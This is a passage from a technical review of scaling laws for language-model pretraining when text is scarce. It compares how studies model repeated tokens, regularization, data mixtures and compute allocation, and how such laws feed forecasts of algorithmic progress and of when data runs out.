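Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, offer the most convincing account of why the studies disagree about size. They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters on web text, at 5 to 300 tokens per parameter and for 1 to 16 epochs. For each repeated run they measured the loss of the same model trained on the same number of fresh tokens. The extra loss from repetition, in bits per byte, was close to

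$$\Delta L \approx 0.0203\,z^{1.07}, \qquad z = \frac{R\,N}{U}$$

where $N$ includes the embeddings. The formula explained 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the extra loss, leaving out runs where the difference was too small to measure. Once $z$ was known, model size added almost nothing. What matters is the number of repeats divided by the unique tokens per parameter.

The effect of size in an experiment therefore depends on what stays the same as the models grow. Chai and Xiong tried three designs on the same kind of web text:

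| Held fixed | Model sizes | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Unique tokens (1 billion) | 127 million to 2 billion | Best number of epochs falls from 15 to 4 |
| Unique tokens per parameter (2.5) | 23 million to 1.2 billion | Best number of epochs stays around 4 |
| Total tokens per parameter (20), half of them from a subset seen 8 times | 45 million to 1.2 billion | Extra loss falls from 0.032 to 0.022 bits per byte |

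Larger models need fewer epochs in the first design, which is the only one that gives them less unique text per parameter. Xue and colleagues also kept the unique text fixed. The formula roughly predicts the small decline in the third design, because embeddings make up a smaller share of a larger model.

To measure what a repeated token is worth, Chai and Xiong looked up how many fresh tokens would have given the same model the same loss. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average over all repeated tokens fell to one half at a critical number of epochs, which hardly depended on model size:

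$$\text{critical epochs} \approx 2.7\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{0.24}$$

The measured values were four to five epochs at up to 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300.

The four-epoch rule suggests that repeated tokens are nearly as good as fresh ones. This measurement is much lower, partly because it attributes the whole increase in loss to the data. Counted the same way, a repeated token is worth 0.69 of a fresh one under the law of Muennighoff and colleagues, at four epochs and 20 tokens per parameter, rather than 0.91. That is still higher than the value Chai and Xiong measured, which was a little over half. Their formula gives an extra loss of about 0.012 bits per byte in this case. If a token is about four bytes long, that is 0.03 nats per token, roughly three times the increase in the 8.7-billion-parameter model.

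The training recipe may account for much of the difference, since Chai and Xiong used no weight decay or dropout, and they note that weight decay makes repetition less harmful. The studies differ even more on the best number of epochs. For a fixed amount of unique text, Chai and Xiong's fit is $4.5\,(U/N)^{0.51}$, which gives about four epochs for 146 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues found 59 for the same case. The dependence on unique text per parameter looks more trustworthy than the constants.

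Over-trained models should tolerate repetition well, because a small model trained on a lot of text has plenty of unique tokens per parameter even if it sees each one several times. At 1,040 tokens per parameter, the median for dense models with 1 to 10 billion parameters, the formula for critical epochs gives about 14. This extrapolates far beyond the grid's limit of 300, but the effective-token law supports the same conclusion, because it doesn't discount the parameters of a model that is small for its unique text. Qin and colleagues reported the opposite trend in 2026, with repeated tokens losing value as tokens per parameter rise, but they inferred that value from a fitted law instead of measuring it against fresh runs. When Chai and Xiong used the same method on their own runs, they found no consistent trend, because small errors in the fit become large errors in effective tokens where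 the loss curve is flat.

Effective tokens also can't describe cases where repetition raises the loss. Of 80 repeated runs with a matching single pass over the same unique text, 21 ended with a higher loss than the single pass, so their repeats would have negative worth. Newer formulas, such as the one in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), allow for this by adding a separate penalty for repetition.

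The value of a repeated token also depends on the order and type of text. Repeating each portion of the data several times in a row, instead of going through the whole dataset once per epoch, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Code could be repeated fewer times than prose before the loss rose. In separate small models trained for 16 epochs, the loss on GitHub code ended 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not started to rise.

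### Scarce text in a mixture

Developers often mix a small, valuable source with plentiful web text, and rarely repeat an entire dataset. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, studied such a mixture, in which a scarce source of 100 million tokens always made up 80% of the training text and generic web text made up the rest. They measured the loss on held-out text from the scarce source.

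The best number of passes was well above four, but it tended to fall as models grew. On text derived from Wikipedia, the best of the tested counts was 48 for a model with 35 million parameters, 32 for 50 million and 24 for 80 million. On a collection of formal mathematics and code, a model with 520 million parameters did better with 8 passes than with 16 in all twelve paired runs, by about half a nat. Four passes were worse than eight. The unique text stayed fixed, so this decline with model size agrees with the result of Chai and Xiong's first design. Wang and Kanamori cite a concurrent study in which the best count rose slightly with model size when the number of tokens per parameter was fixed.

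For $r$ passes over the scarce text, they fitted

$$L_N(r) = A_N + \frac{B}{\sqrt{r}} + P\,N\,r$$

As the number of passes increases, the second term falls and the third rises, and the third rises faster for larger models. Setting the slope to zero gives a best number of passes proportional to $N^{-2/3}$, so doubling the model's size should cut it by 37%. Fitted to models of up to 80 million parameters, the formula predicted that a model with 200 million would do best with 9.7 passes over medical papers and 11.4 over court decisions. The measured values were 11 and 12. But on the mathematics and code collection, extrapolating to 520 million parameters gave 4 passes when 8 was better, so the best number of passes probably falls more slowly with model size than the formula predicts.

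The design can't isolate the effect of repetition. The share of scarce text was fixed, so every extra pass over it also added generic text and made the run longer. The results are more useful as a warning against copying the number of passes from small models to larger ones. At 520 million parameters, using the number of passes that worked best for the 80-million-parameter models would have raised the loss by 0.85 nats on the medical papers and 2.5 nats on the court decisions.

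Wang and Kanamori suggest using the small models to pick three candidates instead of one. They calculate how much higher each count's loss is than that of the best count at the same model size, extrapolate the trend to the full size, and keep the three counts with the lowest predicted extra loss. On both collections, these three included the best of the seven counts tested at 520 million parameters. Running the small models and only those three counts at full size would have taken about a third of the compute needed to test all seven at full size.

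## Overfitting, regularization and newer laws for scarce data

The effective-token law can't describe overfitting, because under it extra epochs can flatten the loss but never raise it. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) reports that on 10 to 100 million unique tokens of web text, held-out loss reaches its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rises, while training loss keeps falling. When Chai and Xiong fitted two kinds of law to their 175 runs, the effective-token form had a typical error of 13%, compared with 3% for an additive law with a separate penalty for repetition.

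### A penalty for repetition

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, by Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues at Cornell, counts every repeated token in full and then adds a term for the harm that repetition does:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + P\,R^{\delta}\left(\frac{N}{U^{\gamma}}\right)^{\kappa}, \qquad D = U(1+R)$$

With a single pass, $R$ is zero and the law reduces to Chinchilla's. The simplest version sets $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\kappa$ to 1, which leaves one new constant and a penalty of $PRN/U$. Chai and Xiong found the same combination of repeats and unique tokens per parameter.

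Lovelace and colleagues trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. They fitted the five ordinary constants to the single-epoch runs and froze them before fitting the penalty. Among the multi-epoch runs, the one-constant version explained 95% of the variation in loss, the four-constant version 99%, and the effective-token law 58%. When they refitted the same forms to Muennighoff and colleagues' runs, which lasted up to 64 epochs, the penalty versions explained 94% to 96% and the effective-token versions 84% to 87%.

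The table applies the four-constant fit to a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens. The last column gives the data term of the effective-token law, fitted to the same runs. All figures are in nats.

| Epochs | Data term | Penalty | Sum | Effective-token law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
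| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.59 |

The two laws make nearly the same predictions up to about eight epochs. At 16 epochs, their predictions differ by 0.3 nats, and only one law predicts that the last eight epochs helped.

Setting the slope of the one-constant version to zero gives the best number of epochs for a given model:

$$(1+R)^{1+\beta} = \frac{\beta B\,U^{1-\beta}}{P\,N}$$

For the model in the table, this comes to 8.4. With the fitted $\beta$ of 0.43, doubling the model's size cuts the best number of epochs by 38%, and doubling the unique text raises it by 32%.

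A law that fits well can still recommend a poor training plan, so Lovelace and colleagues also trained models using the plan that each law recommends. The table gives each plan and its perplexity ($e$ raised to the loss) on held-out text.

| Unique tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Chinchilla law | Effective-token law | Penalty law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | $5\times10^{18}$ | 280 million parameters, 12 epochs: 25.3 | 500 million, 7 epochs: 23.9 | 700 million, 5 epochs: 22.9 |
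| 500 million | $1\times10^{19}$ | 390 million, 8 epochs: 19.0 | 550 million, 6 epochs: 18.7 | 700 million, 5 epochs: 18.5 |
| 500 million | $2\times10^{19}$ | 700 million, 10 epochs: 20.4 | 950 million, 7 epochs: 19.3 | 2.2 billion, 3 epochs: 17.7 |

The penalty law's plan gave the lowest loss each time, beating the effective-token plan by 0.09 nats in the last row. The last two rows also show that a developer with 500 million tokens who doubled the compute and followed either of the older laws would have ended up with a worse model.

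This advice reverses that of Muennighoff and colleagues, who recommended smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the difference to the base law. Muennighoff and colleagues took its constants from the Chinchilla runs, and those constants explain only 71% of the variation among their own single-epoch runs. Refitted constants explain 99%, and with them the discount on excess parameters nearly disappears and the recommendation reverses. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Muennighoff and colleagues also trained models under two plans at $9.3\times10^{21}$ FLOP, and the smaller model did better. The four-constant law, refitted to their runs, predicts losses within 0.01 nats of each other for the two plans, so the comparison is only weak evidence for either recommendation.

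### Counting seen and unique tokens separately

*Practical Scaling Laws*, by Christopher Bryant and Hao Liu, puts a ceiling on the loss as well as a floor:

$$L = E + (L_0 - E)\,\frac{h}{1+h}, \qquad h = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}} + c\,\frac{N^{\gamma}}{U^{\delta}}$$

$L_0$ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, which for text is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, around 10 or 11 nats. When $h$ is small, the formula behaves like an additive law with three terms. The first two are familiar, with $D$ counting every token seen. The third accounts for overfitting and depends only on the model's size and the amount of unique text.

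The number of epochs is missing from that third term because Bryant and Liu model the lowest loss during training, as if the developer always kept the best checkpoint. Extra epochs therefore can't hurt in their law, but extra parameters can. With unlimited training on a fixed text, the best model size is

$$N^{*} = \left(\frac{\alpha a\,U^{\delta}}{\gamma c}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\gamma}}$$

and a larger model does worse however much compute it gets.

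Bryant and Liu tested their law on nine sets of runs, each time holding out either the runs with the most compute or those with the most unique data. It had the lowest error in 16 of the 18 tests. On the highest-compute runs of Muennighoff and colleagues, its typical error was 6.0%, compared with 8.3% for the effective-token law and 9.3% for the Chinchilla law. Its forecasts were still imprecise, since 6% of a 3-nat loss is 0.18 nats. One of the two exceptions deserves extra weight because it involved the only text data among the four sets of runs that Bryant and Liu trained themselves. On the highest-compute runs of that set, which used simple children's stories, their law missed by 18% and the effective-token law by 8%.

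The law's most original use is to choose the model size, the amount of text to buy and the number of epochs together, given a price per unique token and a price per FLOP. In an illustration with invented overfitting constants, raising the relative price of data a thousandfold cuts the text from 120 billion tokens to 0.86 billion and the model from 4.4 billion parameters to 210 million, and raises the epochs from 2.7 to 1,250. The direction of these changes is sensible, but the figure of 1,250 epochs is too unreliable to plan around, because the law assumes that a repeated token trains the model as well as a fresh one until the overfitting floor is reached.

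### SoftQ

Xu, Wu and colleagues start from a different observation in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. They trained five model sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100, 200, 300 and 400 million unique tokens, and tuned the epochs, learning rate and weight decay for each of the 20 combinations. The loss gap between two amounts of text grew with model size, which an additive law can't describe. Their replacement, SoftQ, has five constants, as many as the Chinchilla law:

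$$L = E + Z^{\alpha/\rho}, \qquad Z = A\,N^{-\rho} + B\,U^{-\rho/(1+\alpha)}$$

The constant $\rho$ sets how sharply the model passes from being limited by its size to being limited by its text. SoftQ has the same form as Skaling, the outer-exponent formula from Videau and colleagues, with two changes. It counts unique tokens instead of tokens seen, and it ties one exponent to the others using a theory of how models acquire skills.

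When fitted to the three smaller amounts of text, SoftQ predicted the five losses at 400 million tokens with a typical error of 0.006 nats, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla law and 0.033 for the effective-token law. But 400 million tokens is only a third more than the largest amount used in the fit, 300 million. SoftQ's fitted irreducible loss is also 0.31 nats, far below the 1.8 in the refitted Chinchilla law. Fitting a curve over a fourfold range of data evidently gives little information about where the loss would end up.

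### One stock of text, four kinds of advice

Suppose a developer has a fixed stock of text and compute to spare. The laws then differ as follows:

| Law | Effect of more epochs | Effect of a larger model | Use of spare compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective tokens | Loss falls, then levels off | Loss falls, then levels off | More epochs and, more slowly, more parameters |
| Additive penalty | Loss falls, then rises | Loss falls, then rises if text repeats | A larger model, eventually with fewer epochs |
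| Bryant and Liu's form | Best loss falls, then levels off | Best loss falls, then rises | More epochs, up to a best model size |
| SoftQ | Not in the formula, since epochs are tuned | Loss falls, then levels off | A larger model, retuned |

Under Chai and Xiong's fit, the best way to use more compute on 500 million unique tokens is to increase model size and epochs together, up to 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. That takes only about $2.6\times10^{18}$ FLOP, and any more compute within the range they tested raises the loss. But in the runs of Lovelace and colleagues, more compute was still lowering the loss on the same amount of text at $2\times10^{19}$ FLOP, with a model 13 times as large.

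Part of this conflict comes from the range of the experiments. Chai and Xiong's fit goes no lower than five tokens per parameter, while the 2.2-billion-parameter model saw 0.7, and they acknowledge that larger models outside their range might do better. The rest comes from the training recipe, since Chai and Xiong used no weight decay and Lovelace and colleagues used the standard amount.

### Weight decay

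By shrinking the parameters, weight decay makes it harder for a model to memorize its training text. The usual setting is 0.1. Lovelace and colleagues repeated their experiments at three stronger settings and fitted a separate law to each:

| Weight decay | Penalty constant $P$ | Irreducible loss $E$ (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 2.05 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 2.79 |

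Stronger weight decay makes repetition much less harmful but raises the loss when no text is repeated. The best setting therefore depends on how scarce the text is. With 100 million unique tokens, the fitted laws predict that a weight decay of 1.0 or more is best once compute exceeds $1.1\times10^{18}$ FLOP. With 400 million, the threshold is $1.4\times10^{19}$ FLOP.

The last column shows why $E$ should be interpreted with caution. It is supposed to measure the unpredictability of the text, but it varies between rows that all used the same text. Switching to FineWeb-Edu, a more strictly filtered collection, changed the penalty $P$ by only 5%, less than changing the recipe did.

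Stronger weight decay also changes the recommended model size and number of epochs. With 250 million unique tokens and $10^{19}$ FLOP, the law for standard weight decay gives 3 billion parameters and two epochs, while the law for a weight decay of 1.0 gives 1 billion parameters and six epochs. Models trained with these settings had perplexities of 23.1 and 20.3, respectively. The standard recipe had already reached 22.9 with half the compute, so without stronger regularization, doubling the compute did not help.

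Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, fixed the training text at 200 million tokens and looked for the lowest loss they could reach with unlimited compute. With the standard recipe, a 300-million-parameter model overfitted after too many epochs. Making the model larger also soon stopped helping. Even with the number of epochs tuned for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

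Then they tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of epochs. The best weight decay rose from 0.8 for 150 million parameters to 3.2 for the two largest models, about 30 times the usual setting, and the best number of epochs fell from 16 to 8. With these settings, the loss fell steadily as model size increased. The largest model had seven parameters per unique token, 140 times the Chinchilla ratio.

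### Reading an asymptote off four models

Since compute was no object, Kim and colleagues compared recipes by the loss they would reach with an infinitely large model. They fitted a power law to the four sizes, with $N$ in billions:

$$L = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

The constant, 3.43 nats, is the lowest loss the fit predicts for this recipe on these 200 million tokens, however large the model. It includes the loss caused by limited data, unlike the irreducible loss in a law that also has a data term. The fit has three constants and only four points, which leaves almost no data to check it. However, the extrapolation is short, since the formula puts the largest model within 0.04 nats of the limit, and the estimated limit changed by at most 0.02 nats across three random seeds. The exponent is about 1, compared with 0.34 in the Chinchilla study, so each doubling of the model roughly halves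 the remaining distance to the limit.

Kim and colleagues got below that limit with an ensemble. They trained several models of the same size on the same text, each with different starting parameters and a different data order, and averaged their outputs before converting them to probabilities. With 300 million parameters per model, the loss approached 3.34 as they added models, and three models were already better than the 3.43 projected for a single model of infinite size. Retuning the models for the ensemble, with more epochs and less weight decay, lowered the ensemble's limit from 3.34 to 3.27.

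That retuning makes sense if each member overfits in its own way, because averaging cancels errors that the members don't share. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* gives this some theoretical support. It derives stopping times that depend on ensemble size, and it too finds that ensembles can beat a wider or deeper single model with the same total parameters and tokens.

Kim and colleagues' headline estimate is that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text, or about a billion tokens, to match the loss of an ensemble with infinitely many, infinitely large members. This is less secure than the comparison at 200 million tokens because it relies on three successive extrapolations, first to infinitely many members, then to infinitely large ones, and then along a curve in the amount of text. Kim and colleagues also predict that the advantage persists with more text.

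An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as a single model. Training one 300-million-parameter model to imitate the ensemble kept 83% of the improvement and still beat the 3.43 limit. The gains also carried over to a practical case, further training on mathematical text, where an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens for several epochs did better than the default method with all 73 billion.

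### Masked inputs and diffusion models

Another way to stop a model from memorizing is to show it the text with holes in it. Xu and colleagues add a second loss to the ordinary one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}(x) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}(\tilde{x})$$

Here $x$ is a passage and $\tilde{x}$ is the same passage with a random share of its tokens masked. The model still predicts the next token in both, so after training it works like an ordinary next-token predictor. Each training step needs two forward passes, however.

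With 100 million unique tokens and strong weight decay already in use, masking lowered the loss at every model size and for all five random seeds. The gain grew from 0.006 nats at 72 million parameters to about 0.03 at 1.4 billion. With text that was mostly computer code, the gains were 0.008 to 0.020. The benchmark evidence is weak. The largest improvement was from 45% to 55% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which random guessing would score 50%.

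Xu and colleagues put the method's worth at 1.28 to 1.34 times as much unique text for stocks of 200 to 400 million tokens. They took the limit of SoftQ for an infinitely large model without masking, with $U$ in billions,

$$L_\infty(U) = 0.306 + 2.249\,U^{-0.125}$$

and found the $U$ at which it equals the estimated limit with masking. On this curve, 1.3 times as much text lowers the loss by about 0.09 nats at 200 million tokens, three times the largest gain they measured at 100 million. Much of the estimated benefit therefore seems to lie in the extrapolation to infinite size.

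Diffusion language models also train by random masking. They mask anything from almost none to all of a passage and predict the missing tokens from the text on both sides, so the model gets a different prediction task from the same text in each epoch. In 2025, *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* and another study reported that these models gain much more from repetition than left-to-right models and end with a lower loss when text is scarce.

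Both sides of that comparison used the standard weight decay of 0.1. Xu and colleagues ran it again at 257 million parameters and 100 million tokens:

| Weight decay | Left-to-right model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

They reproduced the diffusion model's advantage with the standard setting, but it disappeared with strong weight decay. The results at 140 and 664 million parameters were similar. The last row doesn't prove that the diffusion model is worse, since the figure for that model is an upper bound on its true loss and was obtained with a weight decay tuned for the other model. But at this scale, most of the reported gap came from regularizing the other model badly. Gao and colleagues had found much the same in 2025 with a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

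Chai and Xiong used less compute to vary repeated text, by randomly splitting the same words into different tokens. This raised the loss by 0.01 bits per byte at four epochs but lowered it by 0.15 at 16. Like strong weight decay, it is useful only when the text is repeated many times.

### Scarce text inside a larger mixture

Usually only part of the text is scarce. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) study mixing a scarce source, such as text in a small language or a specialized field, with plentiful generic text. The model gets little exposure to the scarce source if its share of the mixture is too small, but overfits from repetition if the share is too large. Their law discounts repeated tokens from the scarce source and accounts for the regularizing effect of the generic text, so the same number of passes over the scarce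 source can do less harm in a mixture than when it is used alone.

Chai and Xiong's measurements support this. Their formula for repeating all of the training text overstated the damage about fourfold when they repeated only part of it. In their fit to these partial-repeat runs, doubling the repeated share at the same number of passes roughly doubled the damage, while going from two passes to eight raised it almost sixfold. Every mixture with repeats was still worse than fresh text.

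The relation also reverses at extreme repeat counts. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, a 2026 study by Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, repeats a tenth of the training tokens up to 20,000 times. Loss peaks at an intermediate number of repeats, as Hernandez and colleagues had found in 2022, and the number at which it peaks follows a power law in model size. None of the laws in the table above has such a peak.

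*InfoLaw*, from ByteDance, adds the quality of the text. Its developers sorted web pages into six buckets by quality score and treated training as the accumulation of information from each:

$$I = \sum_d f_d\,U_d \ln D\left(1 - e^{-\lambda(N)\,R_d/\ln D}\right), \qquad L = 3.74\,I^{-0.044}$$

In this formula, $U_d$ is the number of unique tokens from bucket $d$, and $R_d$ is the number of passes over them, including the first. The density $f_d$ falls by 60% from each bucket to the next. The rate $\lambda$ rises with the logarithm of model size, so a larger model learns what it can from a text in fewer passes. $L$ is an average over five benchmarks, not the loss on web text.

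They fitted the law to 27 runs, with nine model sizes from 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters and three mixtures. On new mixtures and on models of up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion tokens, the average error was 0.15% and the largest 0.96%. These errors look smaller than they are because the loss changes very little with the information $I$, so an error of 0.96% in loss corresponds to about 24% in $I$. Among 25 new mixtures for the 1.2-billion-parameter model, predicted and measured losses had a correlation of 0.76, which is high enough to discard bad mixtures but not to choose between good ones.

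In one test, *InfoLaw* predicts loss under heavier over-training without refitting. The original runs trained the 1.2-billion-parameter model on 106 billion tokens, or 88 per parameter, and the test trains the same model on 640 billion, or about 530 per parameter. The measured points lie close to the predicted curve on the published chart, though the researchers give no error for them.

According to the law, small models should get the best text and large ones more variety. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens from a source of 500 billion, it assigns 39.5% of the training to the top 5% of the text, or about 16 passes. The fit included runs with that many passes over the top bucket, but only in models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. The formula also can't show whether 16 passes would do harm, because it only allows information to accumulate.

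### From millions of tokens to trillions

Most of these experiments used well under a billion unique tokens. Developers of large models have trillions, which is too far to extrapolate the fitted constants reliably. For a model with 1 trillion parameters trained for four epochs on 5 trillion unique tokens (the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter), Lovelace and colleagues' one-constant law predicts 0.014 nats of harm from repetition, while their four-constant law, fitted to the same runs, predicts 0.40. When fitted to the runs with a weight decay of 1.0, the four-constant law predicts 0.0005.

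The spread comes from the exponents. In the four-constant fit for standard weight decay, the penalty grows as $N^{0.49}$ even when the text grows in proportion to the model. This improves the fit a little over the range of the experiments, but it multiplies the penalty by about 30 between 1 billion and 1 trillion parameters. As a rough check at an intermediate scale, training Muennighoff and colleagues' 8.7-billion-parameter model for four epochs instead of on fresh text raised its loss by about 0.011 nats. The one-constant law predicts 0.014 and the four-constant law 0.038, so the one-constant law is more accurate here, although it fits the small runs less well and this model was trained on a different text collection.

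The disagreement hardly matters for over-trained models. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained for three epochs on 5 trillion unique tokens, both versions predict a penalty below 0.001 nats, because there are over 600 unique tokens per parameter. There is little reason to use very strong weight decay here, since it would raise the loss when repeated text is nearly as good as fresh text.

Kim and colleagues studied the other extreme. At seven parameters per unique token, a stock of 10 trillion tokens would require a 70-trillion-parameter model. Their recipe is more immediately useful where text is scarce, as in a small language or a technical field. A developer can also test it at full scale in those cases, since the entire stock may be only 200 million tokens.

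## How the laws have served planning and forecasting

Developers use scaling laws to predict the loss of a large run and to divide a compute budget. Forecasters use them to project the whole field's progress over years. These uses depend on different fitted quantities, so a fit can be good enough for one and nearly useless for another.

| Use | Fitted quantities it depends on | What else it needs |
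|---|---|---|
| Loss of one planned run | $E$ and the sum of the other terms at the target | A training recipe that stays the same as models grow |
| Split of a budget | $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the ratio of $A$ to $B$ | An estimate of serving costs |
| Progress over years | The exponents, and usually $E$ | Forecasts of compute, text and future recipes |

### Predicting one run, dividing one budget

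The best-known successful prediction is for GPT-4. OpenAI fitted $L(C) = aC^{b} + c$ to smaller models trained by the same method, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the main run began, without using any of that run's results, and that the prediction closely matched the final loss on held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. The report omits the constants and the model's size, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. In 2024, DeepSeek reported a similar success for DeepSeek LLM, whose larger version used over a thousand times the compute of the fitted runs.

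Both predictions followed a single curve through runs that used a single recipe. Such runs can determine the curve without determining $A$ and $B$ separately, as explained in the section on near-equal fits, so GPT-4's loss is weak evidence of whether OpenAI had the right split between parameters and tokens.

Laboratories also have more reason to publish a prediction that worked than one that failed. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) used a broader sample in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collecting results for 485 published models and fitting more than 1,000 laws to them. The lowest error they could typically get was about 4%. They argue that even much larger errors can be acceptable to someone choosing between two very different ways of building a model.

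Including checkpoints from the middle of training improved their predictions substantially, once they discarded those from roughly the first 10 billion tokens of each run. (Li and colleagues found the benefit of checkpoints less consistent.) Models close to the target in size were the most informative, but losses vary between random seeds, so several small models were sometimes more useful than one large one. A researcher with very little compute can train a single model and borrow the exponents from another model family.

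A 4% error in loss corresponds to a wide range of compute budgets, because loss changes slowly with compute. At Gopher's budget, the refitted Chinchilla law predicts a loss of 1.974 nats for compute-optimal training. With a tenth of that compute, the predicted loss is only 4% higher, while lowering it by 4% would take about 50 times Gopher's compute. An error of this size is acceptable to a developer checking whether a run is going well, but too large for a forecaster converting losses into compute.

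Errors in the fit matter less when dividing a compute budget between parameters and tokens than when forecasting loss. The irreducible loss $E$ drops out of the calculation, and with the refitted exponents, a developer who trains on twice the optimal number of tokens for the budget wastes about 17% of the compute. The laws' record on dividing budgets is harder to judge, though, because Chinchilla and Gopher, the model it beat, had very different ratios of tokens to parameters, and nobody has trained models that divide the budget of Meta's largest Llama 3 model differently.

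### Estimating algorithmic progress

Training methods improve, so reaching a given loss takes less compute each year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated the rate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, using more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard test sets, WikiText and Penn Treebank. They fitted variants of the Chinchilla law in which better methods act like extra parameters and extra tokens. In simplified form, with $t$ in years,

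$$L = E + \frac{A}{\left(N e^{g_N t}\right)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(D e^{g_D t}\right)^{\beta}}$$

A developer can shrink $N$ at the rate $g_N$ and $D$ at the rate $g_D$ and still reach the same loss. Compute is proportional to $ND$, so the compute needed for that loss falls at the rate $g_N + g_D$. Ho and colleagues found that it halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months.

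This estimate depends directly on the exponents. The losses show how fast each term falls over time for a given $N$ and $D$, which is $\alpha g_N$ for the size term and $\beta g_D$ for the data term. The fit divides by $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to get the rates $g_N$ and $g_D$, so the halving time is proportional to the exponents. If exponents of 0.35 gave eight months, exponents of 0.28 would give 6.4 months for the same yearly fall in the two terms. Models also grew almost every year in this period, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger scale.

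The formula also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives strong reasons to doubt this. It starts from the estimate of Ho and colleagues, which it puts at a 22,000-fold gain in compute efficiency from 2012 to 2023. In small experiments that removed the main innovations of the period, those innovations accounted for less than a factor of 10. Other innovations in the literature accounted for less than another factor of 10. Most of the rest came from replacing LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, with transformers. The two designs have different scaling exponents, so the transformer's advantage grows with compute. Extrapolated to the largest models, the gains came to about 6,930-fold, but progress for small models was far slower.

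A short calculation shows how this works. Suppose an old recipe follows $E + K_1C^{-s_1}$ and a new one follows $E + K_2C^{-s_2}$, with the same $E$. The old recipe's compute for matching the new one, divided by what the new one used, is

$$M(C) = \left(\frac{K_1}{K_2}\right)^{1/s_1} C^{\,s_2/s_1 - 1}$$

$M$ is constant if the two recipes have equal exponents and grows with compute if the new recipe's exponent is larger. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design saves a factor of 1.1 at $10^{20}$ FLOP and a factor of 4 at $10^{25}$. Exponents of 0.160 and 0.178 would produce that increase. The printed and refitted Chinchilla constants imply exponents of 0.154 and 0.178, which is a wider gap, even though both come from the same study's runs. A team comparing two recipes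 at small scale could therefore easily miss a difference this important.

The allocation rule changed between 2020 and 2022. If the refitted law is right, the saving from the change grows from nothing at $10^{20}$ FLOP to a factor of more than 3 at Gopher's budget.

Scale dependence matters most for forecasts in which methods improve while compute stays fixed. Davidson considers one such forecast, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve the algorithms used to train their successors. In that case, past gains measured at ever larger scales would overstate future gains. Davidson argues that the bias is probably small because companies are likely to measure progress every few months.

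Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a 2026 model trained on $3\times10^{25}$ FLOP matches what the 2025 recipe would reach with $10^{26}$. The gain looks like a factor of 3.3. To remove the effect of extra compute, the company would train a model with the 2026 recipe on the 2025 budget of $10^{25}$ FLOP. If the old recipe would need $2.5\times10^{25}$ to match that model, the corrected gain is a factor of 2.5. Over ten years and several orders of magnitude of compute, the same correction could be very large. Companies don't publish the scaling curves that outsiders would need to make this correction.

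Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured small-scale progress by training models with different combinations of yearly open recipes and yearly public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, better text improved efficiency 12-fold and better models 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, which means the compute needed halved every 13 months. That is slower than the central estimate of Ho and colleagues but within their interval. A slower rate would be expected if part of the progress appears only at large scale.

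But the two studies measured different things. Patel and Han varied the training text, so they scored their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss on a fixed test set, which partly reflects how closely a model's training text resembles that set. They also suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have more capacity to learn from worse text. Some gains may therefore shrink with scale while others grow.

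### When public text runs out

Forecasting when developers will run out of text requires an estimate of the stock, a projection of compute, and a scaling law to convert compute into tokens. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens (90% interval 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion), adjusted for quality and for the possibility of repeating it in training. They projected that developers would train models on datasets of about that size between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier with over-training.

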